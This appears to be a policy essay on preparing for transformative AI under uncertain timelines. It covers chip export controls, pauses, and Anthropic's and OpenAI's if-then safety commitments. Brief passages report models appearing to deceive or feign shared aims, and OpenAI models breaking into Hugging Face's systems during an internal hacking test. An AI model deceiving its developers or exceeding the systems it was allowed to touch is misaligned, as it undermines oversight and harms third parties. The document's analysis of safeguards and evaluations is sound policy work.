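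Advocates of early preparation often argue that preparing too late would do much more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues write that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems may fail where lives depend on them, and governments may improvise rules in a panic. If it arrives in 2050 instead, they write, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will only have bought testing facilities, expertise and monitoring early, and can still use them.

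A counterargument is that excessive caution also does harm, which is harder to see partly because nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never attempted. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot go to present problems. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage the release of open models and hold back defensive uses of AI. If a small chance of catastrophe justifies one measure, it can justify almost any amount of spending, because there is always another precaution to take.

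Neither side estimates these costs, and they are largely discussing different policies. The first side means a testing centre that opens 20 years early, and the second means a restriction that begins 20 years early. A person could accept both arguments by funding the centre and delaying the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a liberal state needs a stronger justification for limiting people's freedom than for paying for a defence.

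Sarma and colleagues also look for measures that are useful across scenarios, but they argue that security officials should prepare early and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building a testing facility too soon. This argument is convincing for testing facilities, but it does not settle how strict the rules should be for models that have not yet shown the capability.

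### Two items put to the test

In their conclusion, Sarma and colleagues write that robust investments "dominate" speculative bets. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Dominance is a stronger claim than no-regret, which only requires a measure to be worth its cost. Even the no-regret standard is hard to meet, and evaluation capacity and technical expertise are two of the strongest candidates on the list.

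People who can design a good test for dangerous capabilities are scarce, and many of them could otherwise be developing safeguards or securing a hospital's network. Leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years, so a government that began in 2026 and waited until 2050 would pay for about a dozen generations of tests. It would learn useful things from the earlier ones, including how much harm ordinary AI systems can do. But if it had known the date was 2050, it would probably have spent less in the first decade and assigned some of the test designers to other work.

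Tests can also speed up AI development. Developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which is one reason Sarma and colleagues give for why tests lose their usefulness so quickly, and a public test of research skill shows every company where its model is weak. Testers can reduce this effect by keeping their questions secret. Evaluation does best on timing, because METR and the British and American government institutes already test models. Extra money could therefore produce results fairly soon, as long as companies grant access to unreleased systems.

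Expertise in government takes longer to develop. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for transformative AI, assumes that institutional capacity will take years to build, so society cannot wait until the AI capabilities exist. That is a good reason to start now if transformative AI arrives in 2035, but the same assumption implies that the capacity will not be ready if it arrives in 2027.

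A ministry could save time by hiring experienced people, but it would take them from universities, testing organisations and the safety teams of AI companies. The public gains only if they do more good there than in their old jobs. Training new specialists avoids that problem, but some of them will join AI companies and help build more capable systems. Sarma and colleagues want to strengthen American leadership in AI and would presumably count this as a benefit. Someone who fears that AI will arrive before anyone can control it would count it as a harm, possibly a large one.

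How much the delay matters depends on the forecast. On the AI Futures Project's November figures, a training scheme that produced its first officials in 2028 would have a 35% to 65% chance of being too late. On Ord's estimate of about 20% within five years, it seems much less likely to be too late. Sarma and colleagues recommend their research agenda even though most of it would come too late under the shortest timelines, because they argue that it would be far worse to lack infrastructure than to build some that proves unnecessary.

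That defence compares the programme with doing nothing. But a government has a limited number of capable people, so the programme should be compared with whatever else they could finish in the next year. If AI arrived in 2027, a crash effort to secure the leading companies against theft might achieve more than a well-designed institute that opened in 2029, in which case choosing the institute would lead to considerable regret. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to begin immediately and prioritise whatever they can do quickly. By that rule, governments should fund testers who are already working before they fund a new training scheme, although both are on the list.

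## Chip export controls and an early pause: measures that help on one timeline and harm on another

A ministry that trains new specialists when it should have hired experienced testers still gets something for its money. Other measures carry a worse risk, because they would do good if transformative AI came soon and harm if it came late. A longer timeline can affect a measure in three ways:

- Its value shrinks. Protecting today's AI models from theft matters less if transformative AI arrives in 2050, since those models will be obsolete long before then. The protection still prevents some harm in the meantime.
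- Its rank changes. Hiring testers might be the best use of a budget if AI arrives in 2028, and training new ones the best use if it arrives in 2040. In 2040 the hiring would still have done some good, but less than the alternative.
- Its sign flips. The measure leaves the world worse off than if nobody had adopted it.

If a measure is merely less valuable on one timeline than on another, the planner may have no regret, because it may still be the best one available. If another measure turns out to be better, the planner regrets not having chosen it. Doing nothing would have been better only if the measure does more harm than good. American controls on exports of AI chips to China may do so on one timeline and help on another.

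### What the controls restrict

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export to China the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models, and the machines that make them. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, traces the decision to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive AI progress. The policy therefore relied on a forecast from the start. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

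President Trump then loosened the export controls, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which is older than Nvidia's best chips. In January the bureau began to review applications for such chips case by case. Exports to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

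Licensed sales reached $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. Nvidia has since stopped them, Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. The company did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

Chinese companies have also been able to rent American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that has restricted this since 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provided that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,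 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that chips sent there will reach China, but it exempts American companies in those countries.

In December 2026, a Chinese company can still legally buy an H200 with a licence, but Nvidia isn't shipping any, and renting has become much harder.

### How much they hold China back

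Controls on chips begin to affect Chinese AI within one or two years, because a company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and roughly as long again to train a model. Controls on chipmaking machines take several years longer.

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, cannot yet fill the gap. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind. Even if its annual chip output rose fivefold between 2025 and 2027, the computing power it produces would drop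 from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's output and chips are improving faster.

Chinese companies can use far more chips than Huawei makes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they have access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including chips they rent, import legally or smuggle. Before the November rule, IAPS, the think tank that published *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, estimated that renting could add at least 60% to China's computing power in 2026. If the new rule stopped all renting, China would lose at least three eighths of the combined total. Smuggling will be harder to stop. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, and senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about it on 3 December.

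A shortage of chips does not necessarily lead to worse AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first export controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Another Chinese company, Zhipu, built its GLM-5 model entirely with domestic chips. But a country with few chips can run fewer copies of a good model, and that disadvantage grows as AI does more of the work, including AI research.

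### How much they push China to build its own

The evidence for the second effect is less direct. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Its customers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and suggests that scarcity led Chinese developers to make their models more efficient.

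Some of this would have happened anyway, because demand for AI chips has soared everywhere and the Chinese government wants self-reliance for its own reasons. When the United States offered the H200, China approved only some imports and attached conditions meant to keep its domestic industry growing. This suggests that lifting the controls now would not end China's push for self-reliance, but it doesn't show how strong that push would have been without them.

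Export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which gives the sceptics some support. In this case, though, the spread may take a very long time. If Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, that ratio would have to grow by about 43% a year for Huawei to catch up by 2035, and it is probably shrinking at present.

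### The case on each side

The best argument for the controls assumes that transformative AI will arrive within about ten years. It comes from a commenter who works on chip policy, replying to the forum post *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*. The commenter accepts that China may catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but thinks it is much less likely to do so before then. Until then, a tenfold advantage in computing power would let the United States run ten times as many AI agents, even if Chinese models were equally good. A lead of two or three years might also be decisive if AI accelerates its own development. The post's author had argued that chip policy comes too late on short timelines and matters little on long ones, but conceded after the discussion that export controls probably matter.

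Supporters of export controls can also question whether American sales would slow Huawei down. Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's orders. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

Opponents of the controls focus on longer timelines. In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that by 2035 the controls may have helped China get ahead on chips, because they gave its industry a motive and 13 years to improve. Ord adds that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines. Brookings argues that, unless superintelligence is near, strict controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese suppliers take their place.

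The lost sales could also weaken American companies by leaving them less money for research, but the evidence is mixed. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs to American firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms. Both findings may be right, since a company can lose revenue and still protect its research budget.

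Brookings based its case in February 2026 on the view that AI progress had stalled. The acceleration later that year undermined that premise, but the case for strict controls is still weaker if superintelligence is far off. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman make a similar conditional argument in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They would tighten controls to the limits of what is enforceable if three conditions hold: superintelligence is achievable, it is hard to copy, and China is racing to build it.

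Export controls might even do net harm on a short timeline. The forum post's author suspects that, if AI is about to become uncontrollable, cooperation between governments matters most, and that fights over hardware make it harder. Someone who holds that view would oppose the controls most strongly on short timelines, where supporters value them most.

There is good evidence that the controls have reduced China's computing power. They have probably also pushed China to build its own chip industry, but nobody has shown that this will outweigh the delay, even by 2035. Planners should therefore allow for the possibility that the controls help on short timelines and harm on long ones.

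### The break-even probability

A planner who thinks a measure might change sign can calculate how likely a short timeline has to be to justify it. Suppose the measure does *S* of good if AI arrives early and *H* of harm if it arrives late, and the probability of early arrival is *p*. Its expected value is *pS* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive when

*p* > *H* / (*S* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of a short timeline. For a measure worth +30 on a short timeline and −10 on a long one, it is 10/40, or 25%. If the long-timeline harm were 30 instead of 10, it would be 50%, and if the harm were 5, it would be about 14%.

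The calculation above compares the measure with doing nothing. If the same officials could instead do something worth +6 on either timeline, the measure would be 24 points better than that alternative if AI arrived early and 16 points worse if it arrived late. It would then be the better choice only if the probability of early arrival were above 16/40, or 40%. A measure can therefore be better than doing nothing but worse than something else the officials could do.

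For the chip controls, "early" might mean before 2035, when the commenter thinks China could begin to catch up. Ord's distribution implies roughly a one-in-three chance that transformative AI arrives by then, so controls worth +30 and −10 would pass the 25% test but fail the 40% one. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey gave artificial general intelligence only about a 20% chance even by 2039, and on that forecast the controls would fail both tests. The benefit and harm values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the formula helps separate disagreements about when AI will arrive from disagreements about how much good or harm the controls would do, which are easy to confuse.

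### When to pause

The same question arises about pausing AI development. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop.

Holden Karnofsky, who did much to popularise if-then commitments, thinks in hindsight that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one that began when models reached dangerous capabilities. He argues that the 2023 pause would have done almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Meanwhile, researchers would have lost many opportunities to study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and the world would have lost time to learn about the technology. On this view, a pause becomes more valuable as AI gets closer to dangerous capabilities, because researchers have more to study and the pause can prevent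 more harm.

One reply is that the political opportunity for a pause may not come at the ideal time. People were unusually alarmed about AI in 2023, and a movement that let that opportunity pass might not get another. A critic of if-then commitments who debated the question with Karnofsky doubted that a short pause in recent years would have been useful in itself, but would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely. Ideally, the critic would have paused at about the level of capability expected in early 2027. But governments were nowhere near being able to coordinate a global pause by then, so the critic concluded that they should pause as soon as they could. If a pause takes years to organise, its supporters have to start organising well before the date when they want it to begin.

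By contrast, Karnofsky sees no promising way that calls for an immediate pause could have succeeded in 2023. New proposals to slow development appeared in autumn 2026, which is some evidence that a missed opportunity can come again.

The disagreement is largely about how an early pause affects the chances of a later one. Suppose an early pause does 2 units of net harm and a well-timed later one would do 20 units of good. The early pause is worthwhile if it raises the probability of the later one by more than ten percentage points. It might do this by creating inspectors, habits and a precedent. But it might lower the probability if several uneventful years followed and voters concluded that the alarm had been false. Ord has a similar worry about long timelines, where people who warned of AI risk may have lost much of their influence by the time it matters. Such a loss of credibility becomes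 more likely as the timeline gets longer, so an early pause too could help on a short timeline and do harm on a long one.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the main political opening to come only after companies have deployed human-level AI widely. By then AI may have put many people out of work and unsettled relations between states, so governments will consider drastic measures, including disastrous ones. Leicht would rather spend the time before then preparing governments and softening the disruption than working out detailed policies for superintelligence. This advice also depends on a forecast that a substantial period will separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If AI improved itself from one to the other within months, the opening might close before anyone could use it.

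### Slow projects, hedges and bets

Short timelines make slow work less valuable, but Ord thinks people who worry about AI often overestimate how much less. He considers a book that takes five years, including at least one after publication for readers to begin acting on it. If the book is worthless when AI arrives within those five years and keeps its full value otherwise, a one-in-five chance of early arrival leaves it with 80% of its expected value.

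This is a case of shrinking value, which often leaves the ranking unchanged. A book that keeps 80% of its value still beats a quick project if it was originally more than 1.25 times as valuable. With a 60% chance of early arrival, the book keeps only 40% of its value, so it would have to be more than 2.5 times as valuable. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. Quick work has a separate advantage, because fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so an extra person makes more difference today. Taking both effects into account, Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would remain the best about half the time.

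Some slow projects also grow. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities. It has attracted more than 10,000 people over 17 years. Research fields can grow in the same way, but a community that considered only the next three years wouldn't start any of them.

Ord nevertheless wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more by giving short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on short timelines.

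A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that, on each timeline, every doubling of the money spent preparing for it adds the same benefit, and that this benefit is *w* times as large on the short timeline as on the long one. The best share of the budget for the short timeline is then

*pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*).

With a 20% chance of early arrival and *w* = 1, the short timeline gets 20% of the spending. If preparation matters twice as much on that timeline (*w* = 2), its share rises to a third, which is a hedge. Spending 90% on the short timeline would be a bet, justified only if preparation mattered 36 times as much there, and anyone who made that bet should be able to explain the factor of 36.

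Ord applies this reasoning to the whole community's portfolio of work. One person can write a book while another tests next month's models, and neither has to split each working day between timelines. It is harder to build a portfolio from measures that may help on one timeline and harm on another, because their harms fall on everyone. Washington's decision to sell China the H200 but withhold better chips could be seen as a hedge between denying it computing power and keeping it dependent on American suppliers. Chatham House thinks that successive administrations' inconsistent policies have combined the drawbacks of both approaches, since suppliers cannot plan around rules that keep changing.

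### Why waiting for a trigger may not help

Policymakers could avoid the choice by writing a measure now and letting a trigger decide when it starts, provided the measure loses little by starting late. This works for flood defences on the Thames because the Environment Agency can raise a wall after the sea has begun to rise and still get nearly all of the benefit. Other measures get most of their benefit from starting early.

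The table extends the earlier example. It assumes that the trigger fires only if AI arrives early, so waiting does no harm on the long timeline. The last column uses a 40% probability of early arrival.

| Policy | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | +30 | −10 | 6 |
| Wait for the trigger, when acting late keeps most of the benefit | +25 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait for the trigger, when acting late keeps little of it | +5 | 0 | 2 |
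| Act now and undo the measure cheaply if AI is late | +30 | −2 | 10.8 |

If late action keeps most of the benefit, the planner should wait unless the probability of early arrival exceeds about 67%. If late action keeps little of the benefit, acting now is better once that probability exceeds about 29%. This is barely above the original 25%, so the trigger hardly reduces the planner's dependence on the forecast. Choosing a measure that is easy to undo can also reduce that dependence, because the planner can start early and stop if the evidence points to a long timeline.

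Chip controls are less effective if imposed late, and they cannot be fully reversed. If the United States had sold chips freely until it saw a sign of dangerous AI, it could not have recalled the ones already in Chinese data centres, and a ban on new ones would have taken a year or two to matter. The United States can loosen its licensing policy, as it did in January, but Huawei will keep the factories, engineers and customers it has gained in the meantime.

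A trigger works better with rented computing power than with exported chips. A government could let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres that it can regulate, and cut off access when AI reached a specified capability. The November rule gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, which is much faster than waiting for exported chips to wear out. The companies would keep any models they had already trained, so the government would still have to cut off access before they trained a dangerous one.

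## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: an if-then commitment from 2023 to 2026

A government that planned to cut off rented chips at a given capability would have to decide in advance which capability would trigger the cutoff, how to test for it and what to do once a model had it. AI companies have been answering these questions for their own models since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy gives no dates for when capabilities should arrive, so its history is a good test of how well a commitment can work without a forecast.

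### How the commitment is meant to work

Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and explained it to a wider audience in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. An if-then commitment has four parts:

- a "tripwire", Karnofsky's word for the trigger, which is a capability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection
- evaluations, which are tests that show whether a model is getting close to the tripwire
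- the safeguards that a model with that capability must have
- a halt to release, and if necessary to development, while the safeguards are missing

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace a human expert as an adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of them want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely, and a model with the same skill would make that coaching available to all its users. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education but no specialist background, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

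A company with such a model would need two safeguards. It could release the model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting the advice. That is difficult, because users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. The company would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could undo the training that makes it refuse. If the company could not do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it, which probably means it would have to stop development at the first warning signs.

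The warning has to come from tests, but nobody can run the ideal one, in which novices try to build a real weapon with the model's help. Researchers can give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless material, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of the AI, see where novices need help, and turn the conversations into automatic tests. Most often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is much easier than coaching a novice through a whole project, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be dangerous. Quick tests can therefore show that a model is well short of the tripwire, but not that it has reached it.

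A company can leave a margin by acting when tests suggest a capability is near, just as the Thames planners set their trigger below the dangerous water level. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer of six times the scale of training. In its record of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it never designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one.

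Karnofsky hoped that people with opposite timelines could support the same commitment. Those who expected the dangerous capability soon would expect the commitment to produce strong safeguards soon, and those who expected the capability much later, or never, would expect little more than some testing. He did not think voluntary promises would be enough, because companies would eventually put large commercial opportunities first. Although the commitment itself needed no date, his plan for enforcing it relied on a rough timeline. Company experiments could lead to industry standards and outside audits, and then to regulation, which he thought might be possible after about two years.

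### The first trigger

Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American rules for handling dangerous biological material. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, and Anthropic began with biological weapons. ASL-3 required strong protection against misuse, and enough security to stop most thieves and make theft expensive for a state. Anthropic said it would pause training and release if it could not meet the required level in time. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0, safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away.

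The policy always had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the clause considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then also make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

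In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 when it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 when it could dramatically accelerate progress.

The first real trigger came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it had not established that a model could coach a novice. It then looked for better evidence and supported a large laboratory trial. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Part of the difficulty is that more powerful models become available before trials finish. If capability doubles every four months, then by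 the end of an eight-month trial the tested model has a quarter of the capability of the newest one.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic full-time since January 2025, with the policy as his main task, so he is not neutral. He says the trigger helped because blocking jailbreaks took work from many departments with other priorities. They had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners who sold access to the models used the classifiers too. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like the policy, though he is unsure the result was worth so much effort.

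The record on security is weaker. Karnofsky reports that staff were confused about what the standard demanded. Version 2.2 also narrowed the standard in the same month that Anthropic activated the safeguards. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state, whereas Anthropic had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

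### Version 3.0 and after

By early 2026 Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. On 10 February the company said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that this threshold was becoming difficult to rule out and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained that threshold.

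| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
| First threshold for AI research | A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model can fit two years of AI progress into one |
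| Duty at that threshold | Make the case that risks are acceptable | Pursue the goals in the company's own roadmap |
| Reports on overall risk | None at regular intervals | Every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain ASL-3 protection whatever its rivals did. It also promised to try to match any rival with more effective safeguards, if it could do so at a similar cost. The roadmap is a public list of safety goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic has to explain in the risk reports why it went ahead with its models, including unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk.

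Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to default to a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did less. It now defaults to a lower level, which it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that the research threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. It also stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which it could do without a policy. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. None of these versions restored the promise to pause.

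The remaining research threshold may be close if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. The policy measures progress against 2018 to 2024, which may differ from METR's baseline. If the baselines are comparable, Anthropic's models are near the threshold it used to call AI R&D-5, where its own commitment is now to pursue the goals in its roadmap.

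### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that rivals would not stop if it paused. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. The company also argues that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. This reasoning is self-serving, but that doesn't make it wrong. Leaders at competing companies proposed joint limits in the autumn of 2026.

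The later safeguards might also have been impossible to achieve. Protecting weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", according to a RAND study that Anthropic cites, and would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to reach such security within two years without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

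He also thinks that the prospect of such costs distorted the company's judgement. If admitting that a model has reached a threshold means stopping work for years, staff will be under pressure to conclude that it hasn't. Suppose a company would lose 100 units by pausing and 200 if it were caught past an undeclared threshold. If the evidence is so ambiguous that outsiders have only a 20% chance of proving the case, the company would lose 40 on average by staying silent, so it will keep quiet if it considers only its own interests. If better tests raised the chance to 60%, it would lose 120 on average by staying silent and would do better to declare the threshold honestly. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning may explain why the policy worked for ASL-3. Anthropic could afford those safeguards, so it could activate them without waiting for proof.

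A third reason is that American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the dangers would be clear and governments would help impose safeguards that no company could manage alone. Ambiguous test results made the problem worse because they left the company with only a weak case to present to others.

The policy therefore relied on two forecasts, although it gave no dates for AI. The first was that tests would give clear answers when a model approached a threshold, and the second was that governments would be willing to act by then. Both would have been safer assumptions if the thresholds had been 20 years away, because the science of testing and the laws would have had time to develop. On a short timeline, the capability can arrive before the institutions meant to respond to it, so the commitment depended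 on the timeline more than its supporters in both camps might have thought.

### The charge of a broken promise

Many people had understood the pause as binding. Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. One critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Other critics say people made career decisions because they believed the policy was binding.

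Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a central aim. He had wanted to push companies to work faster on safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. METR's first description of such policies and his own 2024 essay both included escape clauses. But he regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and he thinks unilateral commitments were never a good idea.

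The escape clause is only a partial defence. To use it under version 2, Anthropic would have had to point to a rival that had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and it had said it would then press for regulation. It could delete the promise without doing either. The critics also argue more generally that a company has not really committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the text whenever it likes, and Anthropic could rewrite every version, including those the critics preferred.

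Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would have made it fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the best option. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

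They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and defends the release anyway will not get the same reaction. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without the reports. The reports themselves depend largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. The policy requires outside review only when a model could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security, and Anthropic has also removed a significant amount from the report. Williams and Freund would have liked firmer promises that cost little, such as a minimum number of staff for each safety goal. They add that if rivals are the obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

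### When a threshold passes and nothing happens

Anthropic's experience fits Sarma and colleagues' doubts about automatic triggers. They point out that AI has already passed many milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, yet no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. Models passed professional examinations and topped benchmarks that their designers had expected to stay difficult for years. Sarma and colleagues blame the difficulty of choosing thresholds in advance and arguments over what a result means. They would instead use indicators to organise a continuing assessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

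This is good evidence against expecting a milestone alone to move governments. It is weaker evidence against if-then commitments, because most of these milestones, such as a model passing an examination, had no promised response. In May 2025, Anthropic carried out a prepared response that its business could sustain. But before it had, by its own assessment, reached the threshold for a response that might have stopped its business, it withdrew that promise. So the harm a response would do to a company's business may matter more than the choice of threshold.

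Some critics propose a remedy they call retroactive if-then commitments, in which companies would ask what they would have promised a few years ago and honour that promise now. In 2020, for example, a cautious developer might have agreed to pause if AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close enough to leave doubt. The critics conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place.

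The idea addresses a real problem, since people tend to become harder to alarm as they get used to each new capability. But nobody can know what a company would have written in 2020, and anyone drafting the promise today already knows which conditions the models have met. Some old thresholds would also have been mistakes. For example, a promise to stop when a model passed a medical exam would have relied on a poor guess about what passing implies. And a pause until researchers agree could last indefinitely, because they disagree about a great deal.

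Companies have published real promises since 2023, so there is less need to imagine old ones. An auditor could test each new model against every earlier version of a company's policy and publish the results alongside those for the current version. If Anthropic's assessment was right, Claude Opus 4.6 would have had the same result under the old and new thresholds. If a later model reached AI R&D-4, the comparison would show what the revision had changed, and the company would have to defend the difference.

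### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, for different reasons. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

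In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking in Astra, an upcoming model. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Like Anthropic with ASL-3, OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework requires, and would stop internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

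On 18 August OpenAI went further, saying it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* attributes the pause to Astra's test results and to an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved in that break-in, so the capability threshold, which explains the slowdown announced on 7 August, accounts for only part of the training pause.

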